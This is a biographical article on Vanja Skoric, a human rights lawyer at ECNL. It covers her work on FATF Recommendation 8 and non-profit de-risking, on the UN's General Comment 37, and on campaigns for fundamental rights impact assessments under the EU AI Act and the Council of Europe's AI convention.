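# Vanja Skoric: career and human rights work on AI at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law

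## From election monitoring in Croatia to a directorship at ECNL

Vanja Skoric (Škorić in Croatian spelling) is a human rights lawyer from Croatia. She is Creatives and Development Director at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on the laws under which associations, charities and protest movements operate. Most of her public work dates from her earlier post as ECNL's program director, when she led its work on artificial intelligence (AI) and on counter-terrorism measures that affect non-profit organisations. According to *Vanja Skoric*, a profile from those years on the OECD's AI policy site, she was also an external doctoral candidate at the University of Amsterdam, working on how to develop AI while protecting human rights. Before ECNL she spent a decade or more at GONG, a Croatian election-monitoring group.

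These jobs all concern civic freedoms, meaning the rights to associate, assemble, speak and take part in public decisions. ECNL often adds privacy to the list, as in *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL)*, its entry on the website of Just Peace The Hague, a local peace and justice network. It does so because people who expect the police to scan and identify them at a demonstration may stay at home, a point ECNL made in 2025 about facial recognition at Budapest Pride.

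Readers also need two terms from technology regulation to follow her later work. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a process for finding, judging and addressing the harm that a project or product may do to human rights. A fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is a narrower version that Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires of certain deployers of high-risk AI systems. High-risk systems are those in the categories to which the Act attaches its main duties. A deployer is the organisation that uses a system, while the provider develops it. If a city council buys software to help decide who receives a benefit, the council is the deployer and the software company is the provider.

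### ECNL

ECNL began as the European affiliate of the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL) in Washington. According to ICNL's *Registration of ECNL* (2003), it was registered under Hungarian law on 19 June 2003, with support from USAID, the US government's development agency. It focused mainly on Central and Eastern Europe, where ICNL already had ten years of experience. Its first priorities were the legal framework for non-governmental organisations (NGOs), their finances and legitimacy, and the legal questions that EU enlargement would raise for them, and did not include AI or counter-terrorism.

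Both came later, under Katerina Hadzi-Miceva Evans, a human rights lawyer who studied in Macedonia and became director in 2012. *Katerina Hadzi-Miceva Evans*, a short biography from Open Government Partnership, credits her with broadening ECNL's expertise to counter-terrorism, climate change and the use of technology. She also worked there while it changed from a branch office to an independent organisation. The biography gives no year for that change, but the present legal body, a Dutch foundation with its seat in The Hague, dates from 28 November 2018. ICNL still lists ECNL as a member of the ICNL Alliance, together with a sister centre in Bulgaria.

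ECNL mostly provides legal support for other people's campaigns. The Sigrid Rausing Trust, one of its funders, describes its work in *European Center for Not-for-Profit Law* as a mixture of expert advice to local partners on law reform, research, training and advocacy. One example is Moldova, which adopted a new law on non-commercial organisations in July 2020 after a five-year process. ECNL's *Annual Activity Report 2020* (2022) describes how it helped local groups defeat amendments that would have limited their access to funding, their advocacy and their freedom of expression.

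During the COVID-19 pandemic, ECNL and ICNL also set up a tracker of emergency measures, which covered more than 450 measures from 164 countries. With partners in six countries of the EU's Eastern Partnership, ECNL built the CSO Meter, a tool for monitoring the conditions in which civil society organisations work. According to ECNL, governments adopted or started work on seven laws and policies because of problems identified with the tool. These results show what kind of organisation Skoric works for, but not what she contributed, because ECNL names no staff in its account of them.

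ECNL is small for the range of subjects it covers. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) shows an income of about €2.74 million and an average of 18 full-time posts. The European Union was the largest funder, with roughly €980,000, followed by the Ford Foundation with about €604,000. With so few staff, it is less surprising that one person could be responsible for subjects as far apart as terrorist financing and AI.

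### Law degrees and the years at GONG

Skoric has been a civil society activist since 1999, according to *Vanja Skoric*, her author profile on the American law and policy site Just Security. The profile does not include the group or cause she started with. She holds a law degree from the University of Zagreb and a Master of Laws (LLM) in public international law from the University of Amsterdam. Her public profiles do not list the years of these degrees.

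Skoric wrote her LLM thesis on access to information, the law on people's right to obtain information that public bodies hold, according to ACE Network's *Vanja Skoric*. This member profile in an online community of election specialists is also the fullest account of her Croatian career. The thesis overlapped with her job, because access to information was one of the areas in which GONG was pressing for better law in Croatia.

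A group of citizens founded GONG in 1997 to monitor elections. The Anna Lindh Foundation, which promotes exchange between societies around the Mediterranean, lists GONG's early activities as non-partisan election monitoring, teaching citizens about their rights and duties, promoting transparency in public services and running advocacy campaigns. According to On Think Tanks, a directory of research organisations, GONG now also does research and publishes Faktograf.hr, Croatia's first fact-checking platform.

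Skoric worked there from 2001. ACE Network lists her as senior legal advisor "since 2001", but that is more likely the year she joined than the year she took the senior title. Her job was to coordinate advocacy campaigns on election legislation and monitoring, good governance, access to information, and the role of citizens and NGOs in government decisions.

From 2002 she also helped prepare legislation on civil society, elections and access to information as a member of working groups in the Croatian government's Office for NGOs and several ministries. This work differed from campaigning for a principle, because a drafting group has to settle on wording that officials will accept and that courts and election commissions can apply.

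It is safe to conclude that Skoric took part for years in drafting Croatian law in three fields, but her influence on particular texts is unknown. The profile names no specific statute or clause, and her personal part cannot be separated from GONG's in any well-documented campaign.

She also worked outside Croatia, occasionally joining missions of the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), the election-observing arm of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), as an election expert and legal analyst. Observers on these missions watch the campaign, the voting and the count, while legal analysts examine the election law and how the authorities apply it. ACE Network does not list the countries or years. Its list of her areas of expertise includes voter registration, vote counting, electoral disputes and voting from abroad. The only contribution it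 lists from her to its discussions is dated 15 May 2014 and is about the regulation of election observers.

Readers who look for Skoric's work at GONG may come across Vanja Jurić, another lawyer, who is vice-president of GONG's council. Total Croatia News' *Lawyer Vanja Juric from Gong Named Expert Group Member of SLAPP* reported that the European Commission appointed Jurić, not Skoric, to its expert group on SLAPPs, the abusive lawsuits that powerful people and companies use to silence critics.

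### Bosnia and Herzegovina, open government and Solidarna

Between 2009 and 2011 Skoric was Key Legal Expert on an EU-funded project in Bosnia and Herzegovina called Capacity Building of Civil Society to Take Part in Policy Dialogue. As its name suggests, the project was meant to prepare local organisations to deal with government on policy. By then she had been doing that in Croatia for most of a decade. The available record gives only the title and dates, so it is unclear which organisations she advised or whether they achieved any changes.

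In Croatia she was a member of the national council for the Open Government Partnership, an international initiative in which governments work with civil society on action plans for more open administration. Just Security mentions the membership without dates. It fits closely with the rest of her Croatian work, since such plans usually cover access to information and public participation.

She also co-founded Solidarna, a Croatian foundation that raises and distributes money for human rights and solidarity, and served on its board. Its donor appeal, *Choose Your Cause*, lists help for victims of domestic and sexual violence, education for children from low-income families, independent cultural production, and relief for people hit by the earthquake in and around Petrinja. Skoric's role appears to have ended. Just Security describes her board membership in the past tense, and the foundation's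 annual report for 2021, *Godišnji izvještaj Zaklade Solidarna za 2021* (Blažević, Škrabalo and colleagues, 2022), lists Ivan Blažević as manager and Marina Škrabalo as programme adviser.

### The move to ECNL and the change of title

None of Skoric's profiles gives the date she joined ECNL. The earliest dated document that places her there is *Civil Participation in Decision-Making Processes* (Rosenzweigova and Skoric, 2016), a May 2016 survey of standards and practices across the member states of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. Her ACE Network profile still lists her at GONG, and its only dated entry is from May 2014. If the profile was up to date then, she moved in the following two years, but it may already have been out of date, so she could have moved earlier.

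A Council of Europe committee on democracy and governance commissioned the 2016 study to help it prepare guidelines on how citizens and their organisations should take part in political decisions. Skoric had worked on the same question at GONG and in Bosnia. The audience at GONG had been Croatian ministries, whereas the committee's guidelines were for governments all over Europe.

As program director, Skoric oversaw ECNL's global and EU programmes. Her speaker profile at CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, describes work at the United Nations, the EU and the Council of Europe, and in EU member states, the Western Balkans, the Middle East and North Africa, East Africa and Eurasia. She led work on AI and on counter-terrorism and anti-money-laundering measures, and took part in advocacy for stronger protection of the right to assemble. A set of Council of Europe expert biographies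 lists her colleague Eszter Hartay, a specialist in the legal environment for civil society, as a program director of ECNL too, so a reference to "ECNL's program director" in a document from those years may not mean Skoric.

ECNL's 2025 accounts, published in June 2026, list Vanja Skoric under a new title, Creatives and Development Director, in a structure that ECNL adopted in November 2025. Until then, a board of three outsiders had governed the foundation under a separate supervisory board, and two managers, Hadzi-Miceva Evans and finance director Judit Varga, had held proxy powers to act on the foundation's behalf. ECNL says it made the change mainly because management and oversight were duplicating each other.

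Under the new arrangement, the executive director is the only member of the board, and a Supervisory Council appoints and supervises her. *Governance*, a page on ECNL's website, adds that she works with a team of directors. Four of them hold proxy powers: Skoric, Hartay (now Director of Law and Policy), Varga, and Andrea Judit Toth, who is responsible for visibility and partnership. Skoric was not a proxy director before November 2025, so the reform gave her more formal authority. ECNL gives no separate date for her new title, so it is unclear whether she received it on the same day.

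The accounts do not describe the duties of the post either. In non-profit organisations "development" usually means fundraising, and ECNL had good reason to want someone doing that. Early in 2025, the end of US government funding and cuts across the sector had left a gap of up to 10 per cent in its annual budget. Staff numbers fell from 20.4 full-time posts at the end of 2024 to 16.8 a year later. Project income from ICNL dropped from about €282,000 in 2024 to under €2,500. ECNL still closed the year with a surplus of about €209,000, after cutting costs and charging more of its overheads to projects, and one of its aims is to widen its range of funders. Skoric's new job may well be connected to this need for funding, but this is a guess.

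It is also unclear how much of the AI work Skoric still directs. ECNL's current staff list, *Team*, gives her title as Director of Creatives and Development. It lists Marlena Wisniak as Head of Digital and Karolina Iwanska as a senior legal adviser in the same field. The profiles that describe Skoric as leading AI work all date from her time as program director.

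## Counter-terrorism rules and the right to assemble

Skoric's author profile on Just Security lists two campaigns among her favourite work at ECNL. She sought to change an international standard on terrorist financing that affects non-profit organisations, and she pressed the UN Human Rights Committee to adopt General Comment 37, on the right of peaceful assembly. The first campaign is much more extensively documented, and ECNL is still working on it.

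### How an international standard reaches a small charity

The standard is Recommendation 8 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries set up in 1989 to develop policies against money laundering. Terrorist financing became part of its mandate in 2001. Recommendation 8 covers three kinds of abuse: terrorist groups posing as charities, terrorist groups moving money through genuine charities, and people secretly diverting donations to terrorists.

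FATF cannot make law. Its influence comes from evaluations, in which it and its regional sister bodies score each country against the recommendations. In *Protecting Civil Society in Global Counterterrorism*, a 2021 article in Just Security, Skoric and a co-author explain that countries with poor scores have difficulty getting loans from international institutions and tend to lose trade. Some are also placed on FATF's "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring, which commits them to fixing their shortcomings by agreed deadlines. FATF (2026) added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to that list in June 2026.

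A government that expects an evaluation, or wants to get off the grey list, therefore has a strong reason to show that it has acted on non-profits, and a new law covering every association in the country is an easy way to do so. According to the Global NPO Coalition on FATF's *Key Outcomes from the June 2025 FATF Plenary Impacting Civil Society*, much of the documented suppression of non-profits happens in the follow-up to evaluations, including the grey-list process.

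National law requires banks to check who their customers are and where the money goes, and to check high-risk customers more thoroughly. These checks cost money, and a small charity's account earns a bank very little. If a bank believes that charities as a group are risky, its cheapest option is to turn them away, which regulators call de-risking.

The result for a charity can be a refused account or a delayed transfer. ECNL and four partner organisations gave examples in Civil Society Europe's *Submission in the context of the public consultation*, which they sent to the European Banking Authority (EBA) in 2025 about draft EU rules. Under the draft, banks would have asked customers to predict the number, size and frequency of their payments. A charity cannot do that for an appeal it launches after an earthquake, and the draft did not explain what would happen if the prediction was wrong.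 Banks might also have checked with public authorities that the money was going to a legitimate destination. A group that funds human rights work under an authoritarian government cannot realistically ask that government to vouch for the recipients.

### Why regulators single out non-profits

FATF wrote the first version of the rule, Special Recommendation VIII, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Council of Europe's *Non-profit organisations* says it did so because the sector was vulnerable to abuse for financing terrorism. FATF's 2023 *Public Consultation on draft amendment text* adds that charities enjoy public trust, some have access to a lot of money, some handle cash, and some work in or near places where terrorists are active. There have also been cases of sham charities and fraudulent fundraising.

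This is a reasonable argument for paying attention to some charities, but a much weaker one for rules that apply to all of them, and the non-profit coalition concentrated on this weakness. It argues that governments should find out which organisations face a real risk and take account of their existing safeguards before deciding whether to add anything. In the submission to the EBA, ECNL and its partners cite France's national risk assessment, which in 2023 found the threat to be broadly low for French non-profits. They also cite a study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, that found no significant or consistent evidence of terrorists misusing European donation-based crowdfunding platforms. Both findings are about Europe, so they do not establish how large the risk is for a charity working in a war zone.

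The partners' best practical example comes from the Netherlands, where the central bank concluded that its own supervision was not sufficiently based on risk and was leading banks to drop certain classes of customer, including non-profits. Banks had treated the whole non-profit sector as high-risk. Under a newer industry standard, they start by treating a non-profit as neutral and then look at factors that raise or lower the risk. Civil Society Europe and its partners describe the first monitoring reports as extremely encouraging but give no figures.

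### What changed in 2016 and 2023

The original text described non-profits as "particularly vulnerable" to terrorist abuse. According to *Recommendation 8*, by the Global NPO Coalition on FATF, that phrase led to over-regulation and inappropriate restrictions, and the coalition lobbied hard to have it removed.

ECNL belongs to this coalition, which the Dutch Human Security Collective and other NGOs founded in 2013, according to Just Security's *Lia van Broekhoven*. The Charity & Security Network reported that the coalition had the support of 123 organisations in 46 countries by the time FATF opened a one-week consultation on Recommendation 8.

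FATF removed the phrase in June 2016. Under the new text, countries were to review their laws on the non-profits they had "identified as being vulnerable" and apply "focused and proportionate measures" to those organisations. In principle this was a large change, because a government now had to identify the organisations at risk before it regulated them. The *Recommendation 8 and Immediate Outcome 10 Fact Sheet* (2024), which South Africa's tax authority (SARS) prepared for local non-profits, still had the 2016 text a year after FATF had replaced it.

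The 2016 revision did not stop the misuse. One problem was a list of example measures in FATF's explanatory note, such as licensing non-profits, requiring annual financial statements and making them keep records for at least five years. FATF meant these as options, but in the 2023 consultation it conceded that some countries may have read them as compulsory, and asked whether to move them out of the note. When it published the second revision that November, FATF (2023) acknowledged that countries had misapplied Recommendation 8 in ways that kept non-profits from getting money and in some cases from operating at all.

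The 2023 version first requires countries to identify the organisations that meet FATF's definition of a non-profit, which covers bodies that mainly raise or distribute money for charitable, religious, cultural, educational, social and similar purposes. They must then assess the risk to these organisations and match their measures to it, without unduly disrupting legitimate work. Many non-profits may need no new measures, because their own controls are good enough. FATF also made clear that governments need not require non-profits to run customer checks and report to the authorities, as banks do.

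Small edits in the consultation draft also narrowed the old note's claims about non-profits. Terrorist organisations' exploitation of non-profits "in some cases" became "in some rare cases", and the description of non-profits as "often" cash-intensive was limited to "in some contexts".

The coalition got most of the wording it wanted. *Revision of FATF Recommendation 8 reflects asks of non-profit and philanthropy sector*, from Philea, a European association of foundations, describes the sector's input as largely reflected in the 2023 text. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF also lists as achievements seats at FATF's annual consultative forum since 2017, an online channel for comments before country evaluations, and a FATF project on "unintended consequences" that began in 2021. This is the coalition's own account, but FATF has confirmed that it revised the text in close consultation with non-profits.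 ECNL then published a guide for civil society, *Navigating 2023 Changes of FATF Recommendation 8 and Best Practice Paper* (2023).

The coalition has had less success with enforcement. In June 2025 FATF adopted a procedure for raising cases in which its follow-up process harms non-profits. Two parties must trigger it: a FATF member and either a second member, a member of a regional body, the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank. Civil society groups and the UN's independent human rights experts cannot file a case. The Global NPO Coalition on FATF welcomed the procedure but was disappointed by these limits.

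Many organisations contributed to the coalition's results. Skoric led ECNL's part of the work and can fairly claim some credit for the changes, but nobody can say how much because there is no public breakdown of who did what.

### Skoric's argument for FATF as a model

In their *Just Security* article, Skoric and her co-author praise FATF as an example for the United Nations, which is an unusual argument for a civil society lawyer to make.

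They write that during 2020 FATF received repeated warnings that governments had used its standards to freeze activists' accounts, open dubious investigations or pass restrictive laws. They also cite research that found no evidence that legal restrictions on civil society reduce terrorist attacks in a country. But they argue that FATF listened. It had shown little sympathy when the coalition first approached it, but over several years it changed its standards, opened a channel for evidence and came to accept that misuse of the standards was undermining its own aims. FATF had no legal duty to do any of this, which they think makes the exclusion of civil society elsewhere harder to excuse.

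They complain that the UN's counter-terrorism bodies praise civil society in strategy documents but treat it as a partner for carrying out programmes, with little room for criticism. They propose a civil society liaison office and want a wide range of groups to take part, protected from reprisals, when the UN's Counter-Terrorism Executive Directorate assesses a country. Just Security discloses in the article that Skoric's employer belongs to the coalition, so readers know she is judging a campaign she took part in.

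Five years later, the article's optimism looks partly justified. FATF rewrote Recommendation 8 in 2023, but governments still cite FATF to justify restrictions. In *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space*, a study published by ECNL, Reimer (2026) collected cases from a survey of civil society groups and interviews with 17 experts. Slovakia's government presented a bill on non-profits as a response to FATF recommendations, and the constitutional court struck it down. In Republika Srpska, one of the two entities that make up Bosnia and Herzegovina, civil society groups complained that the authorities were using anti-money-laundering rules to justify a "foreign agents" law. Bosnia's constitutional court suspended that law in 2025.

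Hungary's bill of May 2025 went further. It would have made banks watch for foreign funding of civil society groups and put the groups' leaders in the same high-risk category as politicians. The Hungarian bankers' association called the bill impossible to comply with. Reimer notes that the bankers were worried about cost and reputation, and were not particularly concerned about civic freedoms, but they were still useful allies. According to its annual report for 2025, ECNL deliberately presented the bill as a threat to financial regulation as well as to rights, to widen the opposition.

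Some of the coalition's members have also become less patient. A later article on Just Security describes years of frustrated attempts to warn about FATF and discusses whether gradual reform is still the best method or whether the sector should push for more radical change.

### The EU's new anti-money-laundering rules

In May 2024 the EU adopted a package of laws that will remove much of the variation between national rules in this field from July 2027. The EBA drafted the technical standards that set out the details, and a new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) then took them over.

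One of these standards sets out how supervisors rate each bank. They score the risk in its customers, products, sales channels and locations, then score its controls, and combine the two into a score for the risk that remains. The first draft included the number of non-profit customers in the data for this calculation. ECNL and its partners objected that each charity a bank served could then make the bank look riskier, which would encourage banks to drop charities as customers, a practice known as de-risking. They asked the EBA to delete this item and a count of philanthropic projects on crowdfunding platforms. AFME, an association of banks and other financial firms, also warned of de-risking if supervisors linked the number of non-profit customers to risk.

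ECNL reports that, as a result of the campaign, having non-profits as clients no longer raises a bank's risk profile, and philanthropic projects no longer count as riskier than other crowdfunding. The EBA's (2025) press release announcing its final advice does not mention non-profits. AMLA's *Draft RTS on the assessment of the inherent and residual risk profile* adopts the EBA's proposals without changing their substance.

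Even if the EBA made both changes, ECNL's wording is somewhat too strong. AMLA's December 2025 text was a draft for the European Commission to adopt. It also governs how supervisors rate banks, while banks assess risk separately. Deleting the item would remove one reason for a bank to avoid charities, but a cautious bank could still decide that a particular charity is too much trouble.

### General Comment 37

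The second campaign concerned a general comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, a group of independent experts who monitor how states carry out the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In its general comments, the Committee explains how it interprets parts of the treaty. These comments do not bind states in the way the treaty does, but the Committee relies on them when it reviews countries and decides complaints, and lawyers cite them in court.

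General Comment 37, which the Committee adopted in July 2020, interprets Article 21, the right of peaceful assembly. It confirms that the right covers gatherings online as well as in streets and buildings. States must not block or slow internet connections to hinder a peaceful assembly. Under the three-part test of human rights law, any restriction must be lawful, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate.

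The Committee accepts that the authorities may sometimes need to collect information about an assembly, but says they must respect privacy when they do so and never use the information to intimidate participants. It also says that people still have a right to privacy when they demonstrate in public. Using facial recognition to identify individuals in a crowd can violate that right, as can monitoring social media to find out who took part. This is directly relevant to cases such as Hungary's March 2025 law, which banned Pride events and expanded the use of facial recognition against peaceful protesters.

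Skoric's role is harder to determine here than in the FATF campaign. Just Security credits her with advocacy for the Comment's adoption but does not link her or ECNL to any particular passage. ECNL has continued to work on UN protest standards. In 2025 it reported contributing to guidelines by the UN Special Rapporteur on Environmental Defenders for protecting activists, including those who use peaceful civil disobedience.

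Skoric's profiles on Just Security and CPDP list her AI work alongside her other work but don't include how she came to it, so it is unclear whether the passages on surveillance led her to AI.

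## ECNL's campaign for human rights assessments in AI law

In 2021 ECNL began asking European lawmakers to make human rights assessments of AI compulsory. It made this request to the Council of Europe, which was preparing an international treaty on AI, and to the European Union, which was preparing the AI Act. Both eventually adopted some form of assessment, but neither went as far as ECNL wanted.

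### Who does what in the AI work

Marlena Wisniak also led ECNL's policy and advocacy on AI, according to her profile at ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague. Most likely, Skoric, as program director, was responsible for the whole portfolio, while Wisniak, then senior legal manager, ran much of the policy work. Wisniak had previously overseen content governance on Twitter's legal team. ECNL now lists Francesca Fanucci, another lawyer on the early AI work, as its Head of Law and Policy.

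ECNL's AI work extends beyond impact assessments. Its *Impact Report 2025* describes a review of more than 200 academic papers on the use of large language models to moderate online content. ECNL concluded that the models are more promising for helping human moderators, for example by explaining decisions and speeding up appeals, than for removing posts. It also studied how governments use national security to avoid AI rules. Through the Conference of INGOs, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, it contributed to the chapter on law enforcement and public security in a new handbook on AI and human rights. The report names Skoric in its staff acknowledgements but does not link her to any of these projects.

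Skoric's OECD profile links to a blog post but lists no expert group. The blog, *The AI Wonk*, accepts guest contributors as well as members of the OECD's expert network, so the profile shows only that she contributed to the blog. ECNL itself says that it contributes to OECD working groups.

### The HUDERIA paper and the Council of Europe treaty

Before the Council of Europe drafted its AI treaty, a committee called CAHAI studied whether a treaty was feasible. The committee proposed a standard method, HUDERIA, for assessing AI's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. ECNL and Data & Society, an American research organisation, responded in 2021 with a paper on how to design the method.

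Data & Society and ECNL's *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* names five people from Data & Society and three from ECNL: Fanucci, Wisniak and Skoric. It also credits the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, with significant contributions. Skoric therefore shares responsibility for the paper, which does not identify who wrote which part.

The paper cites the Council of Europe's public consultation as evidence of support. Of respondents, 81% chose impact assessments as a way to govern AI, compared with 70% for audits and 51% for certification and quality labels. Civil society was the largest group, with 31% of submissions. ECNL had helped shape this sample by publishing a guide to answering the survey and holding workshops. But even if every civil society respondent chose impact assessments, about 72% of the others must have done so too, assuming both percentages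 count the same people. Support was broad among respondents, although people who answer a consultation on AI rules are not typical of the public.

In the paper, Data & Society and ECNL mainly argued that a company is accountable only if an outside body can question it, judge its answers and impose consequences. A company that assesses its own product and files away the result does not meet this standard. The two organizations therefore wanted companies to submit their assessments to a public body that could approve a product or demand changes.

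They also wanted the law to specify when an assessment is compulsory, and to cover the whole life of a system, from the first idea to its use. Developers would publish the results and translate them for the communities most likely to be affected. Marginalised groups would have real power over decisions, possibly including a veto, and civil society groups would get funding to take part and a right to contest the findings. Criminal justice, national security and border control would not be exempt from scrutiny.

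The paper acknowledges that human rights impact assessments have weaknesses. They cannot identify every harm in advance, they do not require anyone to change anything, and a company can use one to justify a decision it has already made. Regulators also probably cannot examine every AI system closely, so they have to select the risky ones, but they need an assessment to identify them. The paper suggests a shorter risk check first, with a list of high-risk uses that regulators can extend.

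Data & Society and ECNL conceded that there were few robust methods for predicting the harm an AI system would do. They were asking for a legal duty to carry out assessments before anyone had shown that the assessments worked. They argued that a duty would lead people to develop methods, and that governments should run pilots and study whether assessments improved accountability. This is reasonable, but it means that some of the first compulsory assessments will be experimental.

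The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 16 requires states that join to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, states may apply the convention's obligations directly or take other appropriate measures.

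The Council of Europe's AI committee adopted HUDERIA that November as non-binding guidance. States must still have some way of assessing risks, but they may use HUDERIA, adapt it or choose another method. The 2021 paper had recommended a much stronger system, with compulsory use of HUDERIA and outside review. ECNL also criticises the broad national security exemptions in the convention and the EU AI Act.

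### How Article 27 entered the AI Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act divided AI systems by level of risk, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The proposal gave deployers some duties but did not require them to assess the systems' impact on fundamental rights.

In a second paper, announced in *Recommendations for incorporating human rights into AI impact assessments*, ECNL and Data & Society asked the EU to add such a requirement. They argued that without an assessment there is little evidence for deciding how risky a system is. In the HUDERIA paper, they had already criticised the Commission's draft for rating the risk of emotion recognition too low and for allowing risk assessments of people in criminal justice and asylum cases instead of banning them. Skoric also criticised the draft laws in her academic work.

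The European Parliament included a fundamental rights impact assessment in its negotiating position of June 2023. Its version applied to almost all deployers of high-risk systems and required most of them to involve representatives of the people affected. The member states' version did not require an assessment. The two sides agreed on a narrower requirement, which became Article 27 of the AI Act. ECNL was one of many organisations that had asked for an assessment, so it can claim only part of the credit.

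According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty applies to public bodies, to private organisations that provide public services, and to deployers of high-risk systems that judge people's creditworthiness or that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a training module for civil society, gives the example of a private hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first.

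Systems for managing critical infrastructure are exempt from this assessment, and so are most private companies outside banking and insurance. For instance, an ordinary company that screens job applicants with AI does not have to carry one out, even though the system is high-risk.

Deployers must complete the assessment before they first use the system. Agent Liability EU's *90 day FRIA countdown deployer checklist Article 27* lists the contents:

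- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- the groups of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer must then send the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and update the information when it goes out of date. Springlex (2024), an online copy of the law, notes that deployers may be exempt from this notification under Article 46, which covers emergency authorisations.

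Article 27 still lacks several requirements that ECNL considers essential. It does not require deployers to consult the people affected, although a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction encourages it. Public authorities must publish a summary of their findings in an EU database, but banks and insurers need not. Entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed part of the database. ECNL had asked the Council of Europe for more openness in these areas. It now advises groups to use freedom of information laws to request the full assessments.

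### The dispute over delaying the Act

The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 3 July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked the Commission for a two-year pause on some obligations, including those for high-risk systems. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could damage Europe's competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. The next day, the Commission's spokesperson ruled out any pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

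On 9 July, ECNL published a letter against any delay with the Brussels office of the Center for Democracy and Technology, the consumer organisation BEUC and the network European Digital Rights (EDRi). Forty-three organisations and nine individuals signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025).

Supporters of a delay pointed out that the technical standards were not ready. Companies wanted them because a system that meets the standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The signatories replied that industry was mainly responsible for the slow progress. They also feared that a small revision would grow into a large one, as they believed had happened with the EU's rules on corporate sustainability. They asked the Commission to enforce the Act and to base any changes on evidence and a public consultation. Karolina Iwanska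 comments on behalf of the organisation in ECNL's *Open letter against attempts to delay or reopen the AI Act* (2025). Skoric is not among the individual signatories.

The Commission changed its position within months and proposed amendments in November 2025. They entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules were due to apply. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 27 covers only systems on the list, so deployers have 16 more months before they must carry out the assessments.

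Some delay had good practical reasons behind it. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first harmonised standard under the Act only in October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. National authorities were late too. But these reasons are stronger for providers, who need technical standards to build their products, than for deployers. A city council does not need an engineering standard to ask who might wrongly lose a benefit, although it does need information from the provider.

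The amendments left most of Article 27 in place. A deployer that has already done a data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law requires for certain uses of personal data, may now refer to it or copy parts of it into its Article 27 assessment. The Commission's AI Office must allow for this in its template questionnaire. The change should reduce repeated work, but it could also encourage deployers to copy the privacy section and give little thought to discrimination or free expression, a pattern ECNL lists as a sign of a weak assessment.

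Other amendments softened the duty to train staff in AI and banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release, presents the package as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's briefing, tells businesses that they have more time but not materially less work. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. ECNL lost the argument over timing, but the assessments remain in the law.

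Another of the letter's requests was also slow to get results. The Act provides for an Advisory Forum through which civil society and others can advise on how to apply it. Applications closed in September 2025, but the AI Office had still not set up the forum by April 2026, so ECNL coordinated another letter that month, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*.

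### Involving the people affected

Since Article 27 does not make consultation compulsory, ECNL has tried to show organisations how to do it and why it is useful. Between 2022 and 2025 it developed the Framework for Meaningful Engagement with its partner SocietyInside and more than 300 individuals and groups. ECNL sets three conditions for meaningful engagement: the purpose must serve affected communities as well as the developer, a wide range of people must join early enough to influence decisions, and the organisers must act on what they hear and report back.

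ECNL tested the framework in two pilots. With the social media platform Discord, it worked on algorithmic tools for online safety, mainly for teenagers. With the City of Amsterdam, it helped involve residents in the design of "scan bikes", which use AI image recognition in public spaces. ECNL reports that residents' comments led to concrete changes in the system and increased trust that the city would act on feedback, but its report does not specify the changes or how it measured trust. The pilots are good evidence that consultation is feasible for a willing organisation with expert help, though not evidence of how a reluctant organisation would act.

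ECNL also wrote a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Under the guide, the deployer plans the assessment, looks for harms and ways to reduce them, decides whether to go ahead, publishes a summary, and then monitors the system in use, with consultation throughout. The decision stage matters most because the assessment is only a formality if the deployer can't reject the system.

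A separate ECNL blueprint covers AI tools that summarise public submissions to government consultations. The subject is close to Skoric's earlier work on participation, but the blueprint does not name its authors. A tool that groups thousands of comments by theme may favour the most common points. If 5,000 people complain about parking and 12 wheelchair users explain that a new square will be inaccessible to them, the summary could leave out the wheelchair users' point.

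To prevent this, ECNL wants public institutions to carry out an HRIA before development begins. Civil society groups, linguists and technical staff would agree on what counts as a key argument. The institution would test whether the tool misreads the tone of particular groups, and people could trace their own comments into the final summary. Trained reviewers would check doubtful results, and civil society could veto features that threaten human rights. ECNL also recommends paying participants and publishing the whole assessment.

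One objection is that organisations will treat these assessments as box-ticking. ECNL largely accepts this danger and admits that impact assessments are often poor, so it helps outsiders recognise bad ones. Warning signs include a claim of "minimal risk" without evidence, vague promises of staff training and no discussion of alternatives to AI. Campaigners can then use a flawed assessment in a complaint or a court case. This is a good approach when they can get hold of the assessment, but it is much less useful for police and border systems.

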